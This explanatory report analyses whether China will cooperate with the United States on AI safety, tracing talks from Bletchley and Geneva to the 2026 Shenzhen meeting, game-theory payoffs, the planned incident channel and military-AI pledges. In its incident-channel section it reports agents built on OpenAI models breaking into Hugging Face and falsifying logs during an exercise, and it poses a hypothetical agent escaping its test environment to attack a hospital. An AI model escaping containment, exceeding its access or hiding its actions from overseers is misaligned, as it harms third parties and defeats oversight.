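# Will China cooperate on AI safety? The arguments that it will not, and the evidence

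## What the three claims say and what would count as evidence

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are in the United States and China. People in both countries worry about some of the same dangers, including a terrorist using a model to design a biological weapon, hackers using one to shut down a power grid, and a system escaping its operators' control. The harm from any of these would cross borders, which is the basic argument for some kind of AI safety agreement between the two governments. After a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue talks on advanced AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents.

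Many people in Washington think going much further would be naive. They give three reasons: Beijing will not engage, Beijing cannot be trusted to keep its word, and American regulation or restraint would give China the lead. These reasons often appear in the same speech, but they are separate claims, and different facts would settle them.

The third claim is the oldest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, traces it to technology executives. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. The race argument benefits people who sell AI and oppose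 regulation, but that doesn't make it false.

### The claims at their strongest

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, stated the first claim on 8 September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that wants talks on slowing down, quotes the remark to argue against it. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* gives slightly different wording and also quotes him as saying, "Nothing would matter if China pulled away on AI."

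The best case for this claim doesn't require China to be hostile or reckless. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that Chinese companies have less computing power and see slower progress, so they think the moment when AI improves itself beyond human control is still far off. Policymakers seem to agree. A country that sees no crisis coming and is trying to catch up has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it in second place. On this view, Beijing may well send officials to meetings, but it won't agree to anything that slows it down. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, disputes the usual reading of that reluctance. She says in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks seriously and rejects only the premise that its own progress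 is the problem.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, makes the second claim. Nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union rested on verification, meaning that each side could check whether the other was keeping its promises. With AI, he said on Fox News, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). NPR's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026) describes the fear in Trump's circle that America will restrict itself and China will promise to do the same, break its promise, and use the time to pull ahead. The claim requires both that China would act in bad faith and that the United States could not detect its cheating. If Washington could see a breach early, Chinese bad faith would matter much less.

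The columnist Catherine Thorbecke accepts the first premise but rejects the conclusion. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), she calls trust "unrealistic" and argues instead for mutual visibility, in which each side knows enough about the other's fears and actions that it can no longer use suspicion as an excuse to accelerate. She cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects self-interest to drive each government's decisions about safety.

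Trump holds the third claim. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September 2026, as quoted in Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. ANI's *If they can't do it, step aside* quotes a post in which he describes a "conspiracy" against AI that pleases only China. The strongest form of the argument includes an estimate of the American lead, which David Sacks put at six to nine months in June, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he is right, a year's pause by America alone would more than erase that lead. The legal scholars Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from how close the two countries are. Writing after the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched recent American reasoning models, they argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response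 to such advances is collaboration.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doesn't fit on either side. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he asks the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But he also wants to preserve the American lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposals for doing so: restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, guard models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. He has called the possibility that China won't slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. So he accepts much of the third claim but draws a different policy from it.

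### Five things that "cooperation" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from a loose word. "Cooperation" can stand for at least five arrangements, in roughly rising order of difficulty:

1. Talking, or engagement: the two sides explain how they see the risks, and nobody promises to limit anything.
2. Warning of incidents: each government tells the other when an AI system causes, or might cause, serious harm across the border.
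3. Sharing safety methods, such as ways to test a model before its release.
4. Mutual limits: both sides promise not to build, train or deploy certain systems, or to do so more slowly.
5. Verified mutual limits: the same promises, with some means of checking them.

Even the second takes more than goodwill. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning. Sharing testing methods raises a different concern, because a test can reveal something about the model it was built for. Bessent nonetheless said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay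 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Mutual limits are harder to agree on because they slow development, and checking them is harder still. Amodei proposes that companies embed outside evaluators with much the same access as employees, which he considers the key to making any promise to slow down verifiable. Whether two rival governments would accept anything similar is an open question. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This understanding is hard to place on the list because it limits one use of AI but leaves both countries free to build whatever models they like.

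Commentators regularly take evidence about one of these arrangements and apply it to all of them. On 20 September 2026 ChinaTechNews ran *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), which reported that repeated delays had squeezed the planned AI talks into a meeting about trade. Within days the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. Distrust didn't prevent those two steps, though it may still prevent mutual limits. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* reports the new channel and, in the next sentence, says the two countries have little incentive to cooperate.

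Optimists make the same mistake in the other direction. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing security forum in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. His remark is evidence of willingness to talk, but it is very weak evidence on whether China would accept a cap on training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Fortune that a deal between Trump and Xi would be "like a one-page document". One page might be enough for a promise, but the terms for verifying it would take more.

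Bessent's position is consistent once we separate these meanings. He says China won't pause, yet he leads the American side in the talks. In May he said that America's lead in AI is the reason Beijing wants to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, makes a similar distinction. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he sees value in dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a small step that makes misunderstanding less likely.

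### Two payoff tables

Game theory shows how the three claims differ. Suppose each country either restrains itself, by keeping to an agreed limit, or races. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for the United States (first) and China (second).

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone is useless, because even a country certain that its rival would keep the deal would do better by breaking it.

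Now suppose overtaking a restrained rival is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner of a hurried race may lose control of the AI it has built.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The best choice now depends on what the other side will do. If *p* is the chance that China shows restraint, American restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both sides would like to show restraint, but each needs enough confidence that the other will too.

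"Beijing will not engage" is a claim about what Beijing wants, specifically whether it values a win over a restrained America at 5 or at 3. "Cannot be trusted" is a claim about assurance, or whether *p* reaches the threshold. "Hands China the lead" is a claim about the zero, the value to America of restraining alone. The last two claims are linked, because the worse it is for America to restrain alone, the more confident it must be that China will restrain too. If restraining alone were worth 1 in the second table, America would need only an even chance of Chinese restraint. If it were worth −2, America would need a chance of 4/5.

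Verification can help even with the payoffs in the first table. Suppose America would detect a Chinese breach with probability *q*, early enough to resume racing and reduce China's payoff from 5 to 2. China's average payoff from cheating is then 5 − 3*q*, which falls below the 4 from keeping the deal once *q* exceeds 1/3. So a China that would rather win an uncontested race than keep an agreement might still keep it, provided that America caught more than one breach in three in time. The timing is crucial because China would still get 5 if America detected the breach too late to resume racing.

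The tables are also symmetrical, while the public argument rarely is. If whoever wins AI wins everything, the 5 belongs in the American row as well, and an American promise is no more credible than a Chinese one. The tables also cover only mutual limits, verified or not. Two countries racing as fast as they can could still talk, warn each other of accidents and compare tests.

The tables leave out how one side's precautions change the other's view of its intentions. Chip restrictions make American restraint less risky because they help to preserve the American lead, but to Beijing they look like an attempt to hold China down. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what safety cooperation would even look like while Washington limits China's access to computing power. Scholars of international relations call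 this a security dilemma, in which steps that one nation means as defence look like aggression to another and can lead to an arms race. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring this dilemma.

### Who decides in China

Final authority over AI policy rests with the leadership of the Communist Party, above all Xi. Several bodies under him also shape it, each with different responsibilities. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad and answered Amodei's essay. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversees the registration of public-facing models, and much of its work concerns political content and social stability. The Ministry of State Security deals with espionage and threats to the state, and its head has called in print for China to speed up building a system to manage AI security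 risks. The military answers to the Party through a commission that Xi chairs, and any promise about weapons would have to bind it. Economic officials are also involved, including the vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the trade negotiations, who was due to discuss AI with him before the September summit.

Outsiders see the statements of these bodies but almost nothing of the arguments between them. A single statement can also serve several purposes. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American export controls among other things. People on either side of the question of Chinese cooperation can quote those remarks. State media are also hard to interpret. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" in the same month that China updated its AI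 safety framework to include some of Silicon Valley's fears about self-improving systems. A newspaper editorial may be meant to signal policy, test a bargaining position, or just please readers at home. A Chinese analyst would have similar trouble interpreting Washington, where in September the president was dismissing warnings about AI while his Treasury secretary prepared to discuss its risks with Beijing.

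### What would settle each claim

Statements are poor evidence of what China wants, so its conduct should count for more. The first claim would gain support if China repeatedly broke off talks, sent officials with no authority to negotiate, or rejected limits that bound both countries equally. It would lose support if China proposed its own measures, or put costly safety duties on its companies without foreign pressure. Refusing one-sided terms is much weaker evidence. The proposal that China rejected in September 2026 was tied to tighter chip controls. It came from an essay by Amodei, an American executive, and not from the US government, which also rejected the call to slow down.

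The most useful evidence on trust is China's record on past promises whose terms somebody measured. Promises that China had no reason to break should count for little. More weight should go to those where China could have gained by cheating and might not have been caught. A pattern of breaches in such cases would support the claim, especially if they continued after being exposed. Evidence that China kept such promises, or corrected a breach after outsiders caught it, would count against the claim. A corrected breach would leave China's good faith in doubt, but it would show that an agreement can work without good faith.

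The third claim is about time, so the evidence for it has to be measured in months. It would gain support if a rule or a pause measurably delayed American models and Chinese developers closed the gap as a result. The kind of restraint matters a great deal, because a lead of six to nine months would survive required pre-release testing, which might take weeks, but not a halt to training that lasted a year. The claim would be weakened by evidence that safety rules cause little delay, or that access to chips affects the pace of development far more than regulation does. Chinese companies are a partial test, since they must register most new public-facing models with the government and pass a battery of tests before release, and they have still kept close to the frontier.

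## Government talks on AI from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

### Bletchley, Geneva and a two-year gap

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It invited China despite objections from some British politicians, and Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries. The signatories warned that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm and resolved to work together on understanding the risks, but they did not commit to any particular action. China's willingness to sign a Western description of the danger is some evidence that it will talk about AI safety, but almost no evidence that it will accept limits.

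Two weeks later Xi Jinping met Joe Biden near San Francisco, and the two agreed to start government talks on AI. Chinese scholars, including at Fudan University, also date the official dialogue from that meeting. The talks took six months to arrange, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology and security. China sent Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, along with officials from several other ministries.

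The two sides wanted to discuss different things. The White House said the Americans talked about safety and risk, and complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology, and protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. American officials had said before the talks that they would not negotiate over their own policies, which included the controls on chip sales.

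No second round followed. The mismatch in Geneva is probably part of the reason, and so is the timing, since Biden left office eight months after the talks and Washington and Beijing spent much of 2025 fighting over tariffs. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter aisafetychina describes the period as a two-year freeze on direct engagement over AI safety.

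Some contact continued during the freeze. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scholars also kept meeting in a Track 2 dialogue, in which participants don't speak for their governments. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes a round after Lima in which the two sides discussed the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that when Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he listed AI among the subjects on which the countries could work together, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The mention was brief, and the governments didn't agree to talk for another half a year.

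### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Before he arrived, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a plan to launch an official AI dialogue, and its spokesperson said only that the two sides were still arranging the visit. The Fudan account correctly took this reticence as a sign that AI was high on the agenda. On 19 May, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent named the coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the trip's three most important achievements.

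Opinions differed on what such talks could do. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, hoped for a crisis mechanism in which the governments would set red lines on issues such as AI-enabled hacking, biological risks and model theft. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls that too ambitious for now and recommends frequent, regular contact between technical specialists in the relevant agencies of both governments. It advises against treating the exchange as a trade of concessions. The Council on Foreign Relations published a more sceptical assessment of the whole summit. The new Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods", which excludes advanced chips, AI and military technology.

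Senior officials did not discuss AI in person until four months after the May arrangement, when Bessent met the vice-premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. It was the first only if the count starts in May, because the Geneva meeting was also an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said that the Americans had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

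Security officials and diplomats ran the 2024 talks in Geneva, where a ministry department head led the Chinese delegation. In 2026 a cabinet secretary and a vice-premier, who also negotiate tariffs with each other, lead the talks. Their higher rank counts against the idea that Beijing sends people without authority. But putting AI on the trade agenda also creates the problem that Brookings warned about, since either side can now withhold cooperation on safety to gain concessions on soybeans or chips.

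The presidents' public remarks that week didn't match. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed China's position was the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In their meeting, Xi said the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and work together to guard against AI misuse, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

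### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published the results late on 25 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. Each text has three sentences setting up the dialogue and the channel, and they are so similar that the officials probably worked from a common draft. The White House also says that the leaders agreed on a new term for AI, which the Chinese text does not mention. The table shows where the wording differs. The American wording comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the fact sheet.

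| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Has it begun? | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits "related to SI" | Risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
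| Incident channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |
| The new term | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The choice of term drew the most attention. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new name. Some news outlets repeated this as fact. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied it. In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" and all parties could discuss the matter further. It kept writing "AI" in its own documents.

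This is mostly a matter of Trump's taste, but it could cause a practical problem. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, while AI includes even a spam filter. If a fairly simple program caused a blackout, a Chinese official reading "AI incidents" could reasonably expect a warning, but an American official reading "SI incidents" could argue that none was due. Nobody has published a definition of either term for the channel.

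The difference between "established" and "agree on the establishment of" is small, but it is part of a wider uncertainty about whether the dialogue had started. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted the New York meeting as part of the dialogue, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports the November talks as the first. The American phrase "by November", unlike "in November", would allow an earlier meeting, but neither side seems to have planned one.

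The two governments agreed on more than they disputed. Both promised to exchange views and set up a channel, but not to limit, test or delay anything. AI is seventh in the Chinese list of eight results.

After the agreement, Guo said that China was ready to continue exchanges and that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, which was also China's position in Geneva. Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down AI development, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

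### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

Almost everything publicly known about the content of the talks comes from Bessent. In September he said they could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control, and how to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from using AI to acquire cyber or biological weapons. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the exchange of testing methods, he wanted the two sides to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times reported that he also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the countries.

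This was an American list. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary contains none of these specific topics. Beijing may have accepted them in private or agreed only to the general phrase about risks and benefits.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI, and that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Three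 days earlier, Washington had tightened its chip rules again, over Beijing's objections.

At the same APEC summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology almost completely good but added, "we have to watch it". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes both remarks. It also reports that Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions on his return, but that no written statement after the talks included it.

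It isn't clear that the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, the governments still hadn't announced a date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the two sides may count the presidents' conversation, or a talk between their aides, as the November round. Neither Xi's published sentence on AI nor Bessent's reported remarks of 20 November mention a separate session. No list of participants has become public.

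The Board of Trade, which came out of the same series of summits, is a useful comparison. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that China's commerce ministry announced the board had held its inaugural meeting by video on 13 November, and that an agricultural working group is due to meet soon. Evidently the two governments can set up a working body within six months when they want to. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with easy subjects can build trust. The next opportunity comes in December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year.

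### How the incident channel would have to work

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. To see how it might be used, suppose an American company is testing an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks without supervision. The agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The scheduling and imaging systems stop working, and doctors postpone operations.

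The case is plausible. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In June 2026, during another internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

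Nobody can send a warning until someone connects the break-in with the agent. The hospital's engineers can see an intruder but cannot know that it came from a test in California, and the company running the test may not know that the hospital was attacked. OpenAI says it did not establish until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July. A similar delay would leave the hospital in Chengdu without help when it most needed it.

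The company must then tell the American government. Triolo's point about domestic reporting rules applies here. If no law obliges the company to report, it has good reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits, embarrassment and the risk that regulators will halt its work. Governments can't use the channel to share news they haven't received. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said which reporting duties would supply information for the channel or how quickly a company would have to act.

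Next, officials in Washington have to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to pass on. The experts VOA interviewed give different answers about where that threshold lies. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

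In the Chengdu case, Triolo's test would require Washington to call as soon as it learned that the agent was inside the network, while Chan's would let it wait until the systems failed, when a warning would do much less good. But a test based on access alone might produce so many alerts that both sides stopped reading them. A reasonable compromise would be to require early notice when an agent enters a hospital, a power grid or a similar system, even if it has done no damage, and to require notice elsewhere only after actual harm. The proposal that Bessent described in September covered incidents related to national security, and it's unclear whether a civilian hospital would qualify. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the day after the agreement that the governments had published no threshold, and they still hadn't by mid-November.

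Someone on each side must then handle the call. Triolo thinks the job needs dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both countries' leaders quickly. Public statements don't identify who would staff the channel on either side. The choice matters because a diplomat in Beijing might understand the message but have no way to reach the hospital's engineers. A ministry with technical staff could reach them, but it might also be the ministry most eager to study the American agent.

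To help the hospital, the Americans should explain how the agent got in, which machines it is likely to attack next and how to shut it out, but those details could also expose an unpublished flaw in widely used software or show what an unreleased American model can do. The Chinese reply would reveal how much the hospital's defenders had detected. Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, though he warns that distrust may hinder even those. No rules for handling such information are public.

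Even if the message arrives, Beijing has to decide whether to believe it. Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, but the hospital might not be able to tell which had occurred. A government that had attacked on purpose would also have a strong reason to call and say it was an accident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Americans could make their account more believable by including information an attacker would want to withhold, such as how to disable the agent. This is a reason to settle the rules on secrecy before an incident, because during one the lawyers and intelligence agencies would probably argue for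 saying as little as possible.

The governments also haven't said whether the American company would have to stop its test after the call, whether Chinese experts could question its engineers, or who would pay for the damage.

An incident involving a Chinese model could be even harder to handle. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report a serious incident involving "its" models, but many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. If a criminal in a third country used one to break into a hospital in Ohio, Beijing might find out only after everyone else, and it could reasonably say that the incident wasn't China's to report.

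### What the talks have cost Beijing

Since 2023 China has signed the Bletchley declaration, sent delegations to Geneva and New York, and agreed to a standing dialogue and an incident channel, which contradicts the claim that Beijing will not engage. Officials tended to meet after their leaders had told them to. The Geneva meeting came six months after the San Francisco summit, and the New York meeting came four months after the Beijing summit. When no leader was pushing, the talks lapsed. So China seems to engage when its leaders want to, but the contact depends heavily on the presidents' moods and schedules, and a crisis over Taiwan could end it. Regular meetings between specialists would make it less fragile, which is the best argument for the modest programme that Brookings proposes.

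The sceptics are also right that the talks have achieved little. One reason to expect this to continue, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, is that China is close enough behind America to believe it can catch up. Beijing has given up nothing in what it has accepted so far. It hasn't delayed a model or opened a laboratory to anybody. It has even benefited, as Roytburg observes, because Xi's calls for human control make China look like the responsible party while Trump rejects regulation. A sceptic could say that even a government with no interest in safety would accept those terms.

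But China isn't solely to blame for the thin results. Trump has repeatedly said he doesn't want new guardrails, and in September he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The main public American request was for incident notification, and Beijing agreed to it. Washington hasn't publicly proposed a limit on frontier AI that would bind both countries equally, so these talks provide little evidence about whether China would accept one.

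Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The channel could eventually provide better evidence of whether China will cooperate if a Chinese company's model caused serious trouble in the United States and Chinese officials learned of it before the Americans had traced the source. Reporting it would mean admitting a failure to a rival that might never have found out. If Chinese officials reported it promptly, that would be stronger evidence of cooperation than anything China's leaders have said at a summit. If they kept silent and American officials later found out, the sceptics' case would be much stronger than it is now.

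## The pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear and military decisions

Xi has twice agreed with an American president that people must keep control of certain military decisions. These agreements go slightly further than talks and warnings, which don't restrict what either country does with AI. In Lima in 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Scott Bessent, Xi and Trump reached a broader agreement in Shenzhen in 2026.

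### One sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the nuclear pledge in almost the same words in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

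When the two leaders met near San Francisco a year earlier, they agreed only to talk about AI. In Lima, they agreed for the first time on something AI must not do. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

Human control of nuclear launches was already American policy by 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. That September, China declined to endorse a document from a summit in Seoul that included a similar principle. When a reporter asked Sullivan why China had changed its position within two months, he said he couldn't speak for its decision-making.

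China probably hesitated partly because it dislikes discussing nuclear weapons with a country that has many more of them. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* cites Pentagon estimates of about 500 operational Chinese warheads, compared with 1,770 deployed by the United States. It also reports that Washington had pressed Beijing for months to drop its resistance to nuclear arms talks. Chinese officials may have worried that even a harmless sentence about launch decisions would lead to demands about their arsenal.

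The wording may also have mattered. The Seoul document called for human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, a formula that Britain and France also use. The Lima sentence covers only the decision. Suppose an AI system misinterprets radar data and produces a false warning that missiles will land in ten minutes. If a president then orders a launch, the Lima pledge has been kept, because a human made the decision. The Seoul wording would also require human control over the warning. This distinction could become more important for China, because the Pentagon expects it to keep many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030.

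The pledge required China to give up very little. Sullivan said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and defended the statement on the grounds that "you need to start somewhere". Hardly any leader would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without his approval. So China will probably keep the promise, but that would be weak evidence that it would keep one it was tempted to break. The pledge is better evidence against the first claim, that Beijing won't engage, because China accepted a limit on AI, however small, at an American president's request.

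### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

In a television interview on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met, Bessent described their understanding in three ways. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human involved, according to the news agency Reuters. These promises differ in scope, since the first would cover a drone strike on a single truck, while the last might cover only the opening of a campaign.

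Trump was vaguer. He told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report in The Epoch Times, which strongly opposes the Chinese Communist Party. He also said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

The Chinese account doesn't mention military limits. On AI, it includes only Xi's general call for safety and human control, which Global Times carried. That call doesn't confirm Bessent's version, even indirectly, because Xi had used nearly the same phrase about AI development in general at the White House in September (L.A. Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026).

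Xi may have agreed to a military limit in private, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one. With no written text, outsiders can't tell. If the Chinese military fielded a weapon that chose its own targets, Washington could not point to any published Chinese statement that the weapon violated. If the American military did the same, Beijing could quote only a Treasury secretary's interview. The Shenzhen understanding promises more than the Lima statement, but it is much weaker evidence of what China has accepted.

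### What the two countries have signed with others

Both governments have had several chances to put such promises in writing alongside other countries, including at the UN General Assembly, whose First Committee handles disarmament, and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States also launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, a set of non-binding guidelines that dozens of countries endorsed. The table shows both countries' records.

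| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| 2023 | Political Declaration | Launched it | Did not endorse |
| November 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons, committee vote | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | UN resolution on military AI, committee vote | For | Neither opposed nor abstained |
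| November 2025 | UN resolution on military AI, committee vote | Against | Did not oppose |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | REAIM document, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The UN's press summary of the 2024 vote on military AI lists only the countries that opposed or abstained. China is in neither group, so it either voted in favour or didn't vote.

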